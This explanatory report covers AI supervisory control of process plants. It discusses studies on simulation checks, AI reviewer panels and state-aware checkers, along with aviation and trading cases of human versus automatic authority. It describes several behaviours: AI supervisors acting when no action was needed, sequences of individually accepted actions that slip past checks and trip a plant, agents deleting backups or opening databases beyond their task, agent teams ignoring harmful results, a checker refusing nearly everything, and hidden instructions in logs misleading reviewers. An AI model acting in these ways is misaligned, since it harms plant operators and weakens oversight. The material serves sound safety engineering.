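To maintain operators' manual skill, Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impractical. Operators can safely rehearse dangerous faults on a simulator, but only faults that someone has thought of. The studies of Polish doctors and airline pilots suggest that practice matters, but neither tested how much is enough. Finding out could require little manual operation. If each of five shift teams ran the Yokkaichi column by hand for an hour a week, the AI would still control it 97 percent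 of the time.

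## Do automatic checks catch harmful actions?

If operators can review only a few of an AI's actions, automatic checks have to catch most of the harmful ones. They also have to let harmless actions through, or operators will start to bypass them. Two simulation studies from summer 2026 provide evidence on both. In both studies, a language model chose setpoints for a plant's ordinary control system, and a forward simulation tested each choice before the plant carried it out.

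### A check on a distillation column

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, with one product leaving at the top and another at the bottom. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) simulated a standard column from the research literature. The target was a top product of 99 percent purity and a bottom product containing only 1 percent of the same substance. Adjusting either product affects the other, so the column is hard to control.

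Rosenthal compared four arrangements:

- simple feedback loops with fixed purity targets
- model predictive control with fixed purity targets
- predictive control, with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash choosing new targets every five minutes
- the same combination of predictive control and language model, with a check on every new target

The check was a 30-minute forward simulation with nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and valve positions. When it blocked a proposal, it kept the last accepted targets and logged the reason.

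Even without the check, the language model did well when the column started far from its targets and under unusual feed conditions. Its 95th-percentile error was about 36 percent of that of predictive control alone. The predictive controller uses a linear approximation of the column, which is least accurate in these conditions. However, about 416 of the language model's 800 runs at this task broke down, and Rosenthal did not compare it with a predictive controller designed for changing conditions. The gain is promising but does not yet justify replacing existing controllers.

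When the column was already on target and the feed changed, the error with the language model was about ten times that of predictive control alone. With a second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, it was only 1.7 to 2 times as large. Simple feedback loops did worse than predictive control under normal conditions, but even they did better with fixed targets than with targets from the language model, whichever way the feed changed.

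The worst errors came from an ambiguous prompt, which asked the language model to minimise error without defining "error". When the feed flow rose and the purity fell, the language model sometimes reset its target to the new, worse purity, and did so again as the purity kept falling. This happened in 6 of 10 runs at one operating point and 5 of 10 at another.

The check greatly reduced the damage, cutting worst-case error from 11.46 to 0.77 at one of these operating points and from 9.48 to 0.60 at the other. A product that is one percentage point off target for an hour adds 0.6 to the error. But no run returned to its original targets within the hour. The check had passed all the early steps of the drift because each one kept the column within its nine constraints for the next 30 minutes. When it did intervene, it held the last accepted targets, which had already drifted.

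Adding one sentence to the prompt worked better than the check. It eliminated the drift at both operating points. At the first, the sentence alone reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.13, while the check alone reduced it to 0.49. Plant operators would still want the check, because nobody knows in advance which sentence a prompt is missing.

### When the target lies on the limit

In a larger test of 200 runs, the check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or almost a third. A mistake in the design of the limits caused 534 of these blocks. The target purity for the top product was 99 percent, and one of the nine constraints capped its purity at the same value. After many of the feed changes, the ordinary controller settled up to 0.063 percentage points above the target, so the simulation broke the constraint even when the language model had proposed the right target. The tank would have the same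 problem if an engineer set both its target level and its trip at 9 cubic metres.

At one operating point, the check made the column impossible to run. In all 50 runs there, it rejected the language model's first proposal, which was the correct specification. There was no earlier target to fall back on, so every run ended immediately. In the tests without a check, the language model had performed well at this operating point.

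Another 221 blocks changed nothing, because the check replaced the correct targets with identical ones. One more block ended a run elsewhere. The remaining 318 did some good by replacing poor targets with the correct ones, but the same misplaced purity limit triggered at least 263 of them. Under some feed changes, the check blocked every proposal after the first, and holding the original targets happened to be better than following the language model's proposals.

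Rosenthal reports that the check intercepted 100 percent of the harmful proposals, but warns against reading this as a success. The study determined which proposals were harmful using the same simulation that the check used, so the two were bound to agree. To address the false alarms, Rosenthal proposes setting targets slightly inside the limits, but the study did not test this.

### Acting when no action is needed

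In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, Alhazmi (2026) used a larger simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. It has a reactor, a separator and a stripper (a column that removes leftover reactants from the product). A recycle stream connects them, so a change in one vessel can upset another hours later. The plant is unstable without automatic control.

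The supervisors were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. After an alarm, or at a check every two hours, each supervisor diagnosed the plant and chose an action. It could change nine setpoints, switch on control functions that engineers had prepared, start one of four approved procedures, do nothing or shut the plant down. It could not move valves directly.

Rules limited the size and frequency of changes. For changes to setpoints and control functions, a simulation then projected the plant's next six hours with and without the proposed action. It blocked any action that would cause a trip, make one happen more than six minutes earlier, or leave too little margin in pressure or temperature.

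Alhazmi tested every configuration in 39 matched episodes of 48 simulated hours, using 13 scenarios with three patterns of sensor noise each. In 15 episodes, the right response was to do nothing. In another 15, the basic control loops would let the plant trip, and in the last 9 the loops could not reach a new product grade. For comparison, Alhazmi tested full conventional control and a scripted supervisor. The supervisor applied nine fixed rules to the same information the AI had, and its actions went through the same checks.

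| Configuration | Episodes without a trip, of 39 | Unnecessary action, of 15 | Correct final diagnosis, of 39 | Average product, cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control loops | 24 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted supervisor | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
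| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

The AI supervisors prevented nearly all the trips that basic control allowed, but so did nine fixed rules. Full conventional control prevented all of them and made more product. The AI supervisors were better than the fixed rules at diagnosis, where the rules were almost always wrong, but their first diagnosis was still often wrong. Sonnet 5 at high effort was right the first time in only 10 of 39 episodes.

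Counting only trips can miss other harm. In a separate test without AI, covering 64 scenarios, the scripted supervisor tripped slightly less often than full conventional control. But it spent about 11 times as long outside the plant's operating constraints, and it acted in 78 of the 135 episodes that needed no intervention.

The AI supervisors acted in 40 of the 60 episodes that needed no action, even though their instructions called for restraint and they had an exact forecast of the next six hours without intervention. Only one of the 40 ended in a trip. The checks let these actions through because they tested whether an action would do harm, not whether the plant needed it.

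Alhazmi suggests blocking any change while the plant is forecast to stay within its limits and on target without intervention. In a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios, a cautious version of this rule reduced the share of time the AI ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 percent. The rule could therefore prevent many unnecessary actions, but operators might have to do much of the supervising.

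### How acceptable actions add up to a trip

Three of the 156 AI-supervised episodes ended in a trip, each time because the liquid level in the stripper went too high or too low. In one, the feed's composition was varying randomly, which the basic control loops could have handled. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a more complicated fault and made five changes between hours 4.0 and 9.6, including a 25 percent cut in production and new setpoints for the reactor. The changes set off a slow surge through the connected vessels. The stripper drained, and the plant tripped at hour 16.5. A six-hour simulation of the last change would have ended at about hour 15.6, almost an hour too early to show the trip.

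GLM-5.2 caused another trip after first diagnosing a feed problem correctly. About half an hour later, it wrongly concluded that feed had been lost and changed setpoints to compensate. In the remaining case, Sonnet 5 at low effort mistook a feed imbalance for a sticking valve and made four changes to vessel level setpoints before switching on the composition control that the plant needed. At high effort it handled the same episode correctly, but one pair of runs is too little to show that more reasoning prevents trips.

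The paper contradicts itself about how the checks responded. It states that all three trips occurred with no rejections, but also that Sonnet 5 at low effort had ten proposals rejected. Two of these rejections, the only simulation vetoes in the study, came during the episode in which the plant tripped. Most likely, "zero validator rejections" refers only to the actions that the plant carried out. If so, the simulation stopped two proposals in that episode, but the ones it accepted were enough to trip the plant.

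Suppose, for example, that the tank holds a steady 7 cubic metres and an AI makes three changes to equipment upstream, five minutes apart. Each change sends an extra 0.8 cubic metres to the tank, which arrives 20 minutes later. A check that simulates only the next ten minutes shows no rise in the level, so it accepts all three changes. The volume then rises to 7.8, 8.6 and finally 9.4 cubic metres, which is above the trip level. A check that simulated 30 minutes would have blocked the third change, provided it included the liquid already on its way.

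A longer simulation would not fully fix Alhazmi's check, because the check compared each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once earlier changes have put the plant on course for a trip, doing nothing leads to one too. A further change can then pass if it neither makes the trip happen much sooner nor reduces the pressure and temperature margins. The check required no such margin for vessel levels, which caused all three trips. Rosenthal's check had a similar weakness because it fell back on targets that had already drifted.

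### Why removing the checks changed nothing

Alhazmi repeated the 39 episodes for Sonnet 5 at high effort without the simulation, and again without any of the checks. The plant did not trip in either set. In the original episodes, with the checks in place, the simulation vetoed nothing over 468 decisions, and the rules rejected only three proposals, for steps that were slightly too large.

One probable reason is that the AI could run the same simulator before making a proposal. If it had already discarded the actions that looked dangerous in the simulator, the check was repeating the same test. A fault in the simulator would then affect both the AI's choice of proposals and the check.

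This does not mean that a plant can safely remove the checks. Even if the 39 episodes were fully independent, a run without trips would be compatible with a true trip rate of about 7 percent, or one in 14 disturbances. The other AI configurations also had more rejections (10, 13 and 27), and Alhazmi did not test them without the checks.

Both studies also gave the checks better information than a real plant could. Rosenthal's check copied the exact state of the simulated column. Alhazmi's also started from the exact state, and it used the identity of the disturbance under way. A real check would have to estimate the state from imperfect sensors and might not detect a problem with the feed.

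### Using other AI models as the check

The checks in both plants relied on limits that engineers can write as numbers, but an action can be harmful without breaking any such limit. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent assigned to fix a database that keeps timing out. The agent attributes the timeouts to a firewall rule and opens the database to the whole internet. The command is correctly written, and the agent has permission to change the firewall, so a conventional policy check may allow it. A person who knew about the original fault would see that the response was far out of proportion.

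In another of their examples, an agent needs to free disk space. It deletes a folder called "active", believing the name refers to backups still in progress. The folder actually contains the only backups the company could use to restore its database.

He and Yu propose having a panel of AI models judge such requests. The agent submits the change it wants, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of the evidence it used. The system then scores the possible consequences on a scale from 0 to 1:

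R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(BP, γI, λD)

B is the share of the system affected, P is the level of privilege required, I is how irreversible the change is, and D is how sensitive the data are. U is higher when the evidence is old or incomplete. The company running the system chooses the weights γ, λ and η. Because the formula takes the maximum, one serious danger is enough to give a high score.

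For example, suppose deleting the backups affects little of the system and needs only moderate privileges, so B is 0.1 and P is 0.5. The deletion is completely irreversible, so I is 1, and D is 0.5. If γ and λ are both 0.8, R₀ is 0.8, the largest of 0.05, 0.8 and 0.4. With U and η both at 0.5, the final score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.85.

The score determines whether two, four or seven models review the request. The reviewers come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. Each works separately with a read-only copy of the relevant data. The system weights votes by each reviewer's past reliability, and reviewers in critical roles can veto a request. A separate gate carries out the request only if the votes are valid and the relevant part of the system has not changed since the review began.

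He and Yu tested the design on 500 artificial scenarios, using 100 to calibrate it. The main results cover 250 safe and 120 unsafe requests, each run five times:

| Check | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing AI reviews its own request | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Semantic Quorum Assurance | 0.3% | 3.1% |

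The 0.3 percent is about 2 approvals in 600 trials. Several copies of one model did no better than an AI reviewing its own work, presumably because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Replacing the specialist roles with generic ones raised unsafe approvals to 14.8 percent. In a statistical stress test that made the reviewers' errors fully correlated, the complete design approved 8.4 percent of unsafe requests.

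Median review times ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That is fast enough for most changes to cloud settings, but far too slow for a robot choosing its next movement.

The comparison with fixed rules is less convincing than it looks, because part of the panel's advantage may come from having more information. He and Yu labelled each scenario safe or unsafe using fixed tests that had access to the system's state and the agent's evidence, while the policy rules had access only to the request and some data about it. A rule with the same information as the tests might have done much better. The best counterargument is that He and Yu wrote their tests for scenarios they had designed, whereas a company would have to foresee every dangerous request. Nobody has yet used requests from a working system to compare the panel with rules that have access to the system's state.

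The reviewers also depend partly on evidence that the proposing agent collected. A log could mislead the whole panel, and an attacker could hide instructions in it. Using different model families makes it less likely that one trick will work on every reviewer, but He and Yu acknowledge that the risk remains. They did not test the design on physical equipment.

### The same command in two states

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, separated an AI checker's reasoning from the information it receives. They wrote 15 pairs of cases for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The command was identical within each pair but the machine's state differed, so the checker had to allow the command in one case and refuse it in the other. For instance, the checker should allow a command to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute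 when its light curtain is clear, but not when someone is interrupting the beam. A checker got credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

Without the machine's state, a checker receives the same input for the safe and unsafe cases in a pair, so no AI, however capable, can reliably tell them apart. Tests of four small open models confirmed this. Given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed everything and Mistral Small 24B refused everything. Because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe, refusing everything was right 66 percent of the time and allowing everything 34 percent, but neither model judged both cases in any pair correctly. Adding the machine's safety rules did not help, because the models still had no information about whether anyone was in the beam.

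When Taukoor and colleagues added the state, Mistral Small 24B got 13 of the 15 pairs right, Qwen 2.5 14B got 11, Mistral 7B got 4 and Llama 3.1 8B got none. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of all cases even with the state. A checker therefore needs the state, but can still decide badly with it.

All four models were superseded more than a year ago. Current models would probably use the state better, but they would still fail without it. The states in this test were complete, up to date and clearly labelled, which made them easier to interpret than the state of a real plant.

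A simple program that applied the rules to the state got all 15 pairs right. Taukoor and colleagues point out that this result is not independent, because the same rules defined the right answers. But it shows that these cases needed no AI judgement once someone had written the rules and supplied the state. Filters that screen text for harmful content were a poor substitute. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 commands in its test whose safety depended on the machine's state. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands.

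The way a system presents the state also affects what an AI supervisor does. At first, Alhazmi's summary gave Sonnet 5 the target and measured values for the product's composition, but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model took no action even though the product was 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary also listed the difference, the model corrected the composition to within 0.2 points of the target. Sonnet 5 could have calculated the difference itself, so engineers cannot assume that an AI will detect a problem just because it has the necessary numbers.

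### Agents that leave the checking to others

Adding AI agents does not necessarily mean more checking. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behaved less ethically than single agents (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why (*Aligning AI Teams*).

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said the program should catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to either miss too many cases or exceed the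 cost limit.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's programs was about 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's programs. The gap was about 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. These results don't reliably predict the gaps for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic has released since.

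Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole finished program. When they saw harmful results, they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as someone else's job. In a plant, one agent might check that a valve can move and another that a pump has enough power, while neither checks the tank level.

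Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, reviews by other programmers and reviews by the manager. They also tried telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and able to change any part of it.

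These teams wrote software together, so the results do not apply directly to a panel that votes on finished requests. He and Yu's reviewers work alone, and some can veto a change, which should make it harder to leave the decision to others. But each reviewer has a specialism, and a harmful action can fall outside all of them. A panel for the tank would need at least one reviewer whose job is to consider where all the liquid will go.

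### What a check needs

A check needs the current state of the equipment, preferably from a source the AI does not control. If the AI writes the summary that the checker reads, any mistake in the summary affects both the proposal and the review. The checking code should read the tank's gauge itself, and an AI reviewer should receive that reading directly.

The check also has to cover sequences of actions. It can test the AI's whole plan, or include the delayed effects of earlier actions when it tests a new one. It should measure drift from a baseline that the AI's actions cannot change, such as the targets an engineer approved at the start of the shift. Alhazmi recommends comparing the plant's actual response with the predicted response after each action, and handing control to a trusted procedure or an operator if the two diverge. This could have caught the surge in the stripper during the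 hours between GLM-5.2's last change and the trip.

The check's mistakes also need to differ from the AI's. Engineers could build the check's simulation separately from the one the AI uses, or choose reviewers from other model families. They would need separate tests to measure how often the AI and the check fail together.

Detecting a harmful action also does little good if the response is inadequate. Tsai and Hariri examined 30 simulated driving missions that failed despite their check and found that the fallback had activated in all of them. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for process plants in which AI agents receive the reasons for a rejection and try again. If they find no acceptable plan within a set time, a separate safety system takes over. The study used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and OpenAI has since released successors to both.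 The time limit matters with newer models too, because each new attempt is another chance to find an action that passes the check only because the simulation is wrong.

Finally, engineers need to measure how often the check blocks harmless actions. Tsai and Hariri found that theirs wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 percent of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. Because harmful commands are usually rare, even an error rate of a few percent can mean that most blocks are mistaken. Suppose an AI sends 105,000 commands a year, of which 20 are harmful, and a check catches all 20 but wrongly rejects 3.1 percent of the others, the rate He and Yu measured. It would block about 3,250 harmless commands a year, or nine a day, and only 1 block in about 160 would be justified. Operators who investigated each block would soon expect to find nothing wrong.

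Engineers can measure part of this rate before connecting the AI by running the check in shadow mode and counting how often it would have blocked normal, successful operation. In Rosenthal's study, a trial with the fixed purity targets and no language model would have exposed the misplaced limit at once.

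## Who should have the last word, and what does stopping cost?

An operator who investigates 160 blocked commands to find one that is harmful will want a way to overrule the check. Whether the plant should provide one depends on whether the operator or the check is more likely to be wrong, and on what happens to the plant while the command is blocked.

Either a person or an automatic system can override the other's actions. Supporters of final human authority argue that a protective system relies entirely on its sensors. If the gauge for the tank's trip sticks at 9 cubic metres, the trip holds the inlet shut while the tank runs dry, and only a person would notice. People can also improvise when something unplanned happens, and it is hard to hold operators responsible for a machine they could not overrule.

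Supporters of giving automatic systems the final say reply that people are most tempted to override a limit when they are least able to judge it. Engineers may have weeks to choose a limit, while an operator has a minute to decide whether to override it and is under pressure to keep producing. An automatic system can also act when the person is slow, confused or unconscious. Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about who should have final authority. In normal operation, Airbus's flight computers block commands that would take the aircraft outside set limits, whereas Boeing's let pilots exceed the limits by applying more force to the controls. Airliners of both kinds have excellent safety records, so this choice alone does little to determine safety.

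The best-documented conflicts between people and automatic systems did not involve AI, but an AI controller would raise the same problems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In both crashes, it did so repeatedly because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

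The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the first flight, Lion Air 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right, according to the 2019 report by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but that also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds later. Boeing had limited the size of each command but not the total. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times. The captain kept correcting it for several minutes and then handed over to the first officer, whose shorter corrections were not enough.

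Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unexpected stabiliser movement without simulating the sensor failure that caused it, so the test pilots had none of the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off. In the accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic.

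The pilots formally had final authority, since two cockpit switches could cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had used them on the same aircraft, with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302, the second flight to crash, also used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently restored the power to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches cut off only the automatic commands, but on the MAX either switch also disabled the pilots' own electric control.

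The accidents are a strong argument against letting an automatic system act repeatedly on one sensor, but they also weaken the case for relying on a human override. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so the crew in the first accident had to overrule a system they did not know existed. The version that US regulators approved in 2020 compares both sensors and switches itself off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and its strength is limited so that pilots can always counter it by pulling on the control column.

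### A system that waits until the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the pilot to prevent these crashes.

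The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, when the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G until it is clear of the ground. The pilot then gets control back.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists three design principles for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collision, which is the system's purpose. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, and would probably do so if it kept interrupting their low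 flying.

The developers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at their own comfort limit, to find out what they would consider a nuisance. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The developers could then work out the latest moment at which an automatic pull-up would still clear the ground, and how much earlier it could start without annoying the pilot. They call this interval the nuisance budget and measure it in time, whereas earlier warning systems used height above the ground.

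Testers at first let pilots override the recovery manoeuvre completely. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, says in a hazard catalogue kept by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR that overriding the system for 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team therefore stopped pilots from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder. They can also cancel the recovery by pressing a switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force, but a slight movement by a disoriented pilot will not cancel it.

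Air Combat Command reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The company's page still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as future plans, so its count may be out of date. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will also fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

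In two of the rescues, pilots lost consciousness over Nevada, and Popular Science reports that the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it, but the Air Force Safety Center, quoted in Futurism, concluded that their actions alone would have come too late. This is unusually good evidence that letting the system act on its own saved lives, though a count of rescues leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

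An AI controller in a plant could rarely copy the whole design, because Auto GCAS deals with one well-defined hazard, has an accurate map of it, and can use the same escape manoeuvre every time. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust it too much may fly more aggressively. Similarly, operators could let an AI run the tank close to 9 cubic metres because the trip has always worked.

### Überlingen, July 2002

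A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. Both had TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. When two aircraft with TCAS converge, their units coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, established the sequence in their 2004 report. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told it to climb and told the cargo plane to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS gave its first instructions.

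The two aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed only the controller. The BFU found that the international rules and the operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction took priority. The controller's screen did not display the TCAS advice, so he repeated his instruction without knowing it conflicted with that advice.

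The International Civil Aviation Organization afterwards made explicit that pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. This is reasonable here because TCAS coordinates both aircraft directly, whereas a controller has to notice the conflict and radio the crews. TCAS had no access to the flight controls and could only advise the pilots. Even with an advisory system, someone still has to decide who has authority, because a person who receives conflicting advice needs to know which to follow.

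### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, creating an order for $444 billion. The trader then checked the size in another field, but its price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

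The order system had soft blocks, which traders could dismiss, and hard blocks, which they could not. A single pop-up listed 711 warnings of both kinds, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Of these 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the soundness of banks. The trader dismissed all the soft blocks without scrolling. A final confirmation box displayed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

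| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| The trader's intended sale | $58 million |
| The order as entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system refused on entry | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during selling | $163 billion |
| Citigroup actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The sales took about 14 minutes and cost Citigroup $48 million. They coincided with a fall of just over 4 percent in an index of European shares.

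The soft blocks stopped none of the order, and the hard blocks stopped more than half of it. The hard blocks applied a $2 billion limit to each company's shares separately, but there was no hard limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole order. Another control, in the trading system, was too loose because it suspended sales of a share when its price had moved 15 percent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent early in the pandemic and never reviewed it.

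The regulators fined Citigroup about £62 million in total. The case strongly supports letting simple automatic limits override people, but a person finally stopped the selling. The trader saw an unexpected position at 9:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10. The monitoring teams helped less. One did not escalate any of 284 alerts about large orders. Another used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and sent an email about the incident 20 minutes after the cancellation.

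Citigroup has since added a hard limit of $4 billion on the total and cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million. The $4 billion limit is still about 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so catching a mistake below it would depend on the other controls.

### Settling authority in advance

Where stopping is safe, a plant can let the operator, the automatic check and the trip each stop the flow into the tank, with none able to override another's stop. At Citigroup, by contrast, one click was enough to dismiss hundreds of warnings.

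The plant also needs one declared order of authority for conflicting commands. For the tank, the trip could come first, followed by the emergency stop, the operator and then the AI. The operator could overrule the AI whatever the tank level, but could not fill the tank beyond 9 cubic metres without following the bypass procedure. Everyone who can send a command has to know this order, including the supplier's remote engineers and anyone controlling the equipment upstream. Otherwise, an engineer might reopen the inlet just after the operator has closed it.

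Operators need to see which controller is in charge and what it is allowed to do. The screen could show that the AI is controlling the inflow, that its limit is 0.2 cubic metres a minute and that the trip is active. It should also warn of a takeover. Auto GCAS displays two arrows that move towards each other as a recovery approaches, and the test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrows helped them anticipate the recovery.

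Limiting the size of each command is not enough if the AI can repeat the command. Suppose the AI may add 0.5 cubic metres at a time, and an operator who disagrees drains 0.3 after each addition. If the operator's correction also resets the AI's allowance, as it did with MCAS, the tank gains 0.2 cubic metres each time and rises from 7 to 9 cubic metres in ten rounds. The allowance should therefore cover the AI's total additions over a period, whatever the operator does in between. If an operator has reversed the same command twice, the control layer could disconnect the AI until someone finds out why the operator and the AI disagree.

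Control should pass smoothly from one controller to another, as it does when Google's cooling AI hands over to its local rules. Suppose the AI has set a tank's inlet flow to 0.7 cubic metres a minute, while an idle fallback controller has calculated 0.2. Switching straight to 0.2 would cut the flow abruptly and disturb the equipment upstream. Engineers avoid this by making the idle controller track the actual valve position, so that it starts at 0.7 and then moves gradually towards its own value. If the tank is about to overflow, the trip should bypass this gradual transfer and shut the valve immediately.

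The emergency stop must not depend on the AI, or on the network and software that connect it to the plant. For the tank, a button could release the air pressure that holds the spring-loaded trip valve open. International machinery standards require an emergency stop to take priority over other functions in every operating mode. The stop can either cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt first, which is safer for a heavy spinning part that needs power to brake. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Unlike the switches on the 737 MAX, a stop should also leave people with the tools they need.

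### Spurious trips and voting

An unnecessary shutdown, known as a spurious trip, wastes material and production. Restarting a plant can also be dangerous, because levels and temperatures are changing and some of the usual protections may be off. In 2005, workers overfilled a tower while restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people, according to the US Chemical Safety Board.

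Engineers can reduce spurious trips by having several sensors vote. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, the plant trips if either of two gauges reads high. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, it trips if at least two of three gauges do. Suppose each of the tank's gauges gives a false high reading once in 10 years and, once in 50 years, develops a dangerous fault that keeps it from detecting a high level. Staff test the gauges yearly and fix false readings within a day.

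Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults (0.02 a year), T the time between tests (1 year), s the rate of false high readings (0.1 a year) and r the repair time (1/365 of a year). If the gauges fail independently, the approximate results are:

| Arrangement | Probability of failing when needed | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One gauge | λT/2 = 1 in 100 | s = one in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 = 1 in 7,500 | 2s = one in 5 years |
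| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² = 1 in 2,500 | 6s²r = one in 6,000 years |

A second gauge makes the trip much more reliable but doubles the number of spurious trips, because either gauge can cause one. With two-out-of-three voting, two gauges have to be wrong at the same time to cause a spurious trip, so spurious trips almost disappear. The protection is somewhat weaker than with one-out-of-two voting, since the failure of any two of the three gauges disables it.

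In practice, common-cause failures matter more than the table suggests. If 5 percent of each kind of fault affects all the gauges at once, one-out-of-two voting fails about 1 time in 1,600 when needed and two-out-of-three about 1 time in 1,200, so they protect almost equally well. But a plant with 40 such tanks would have about eight spurious trips a year with one-out-of-two voting, and about one every five years with two-out-of-three. Avoiding those extra trips is usually worth the price of a third gauge.

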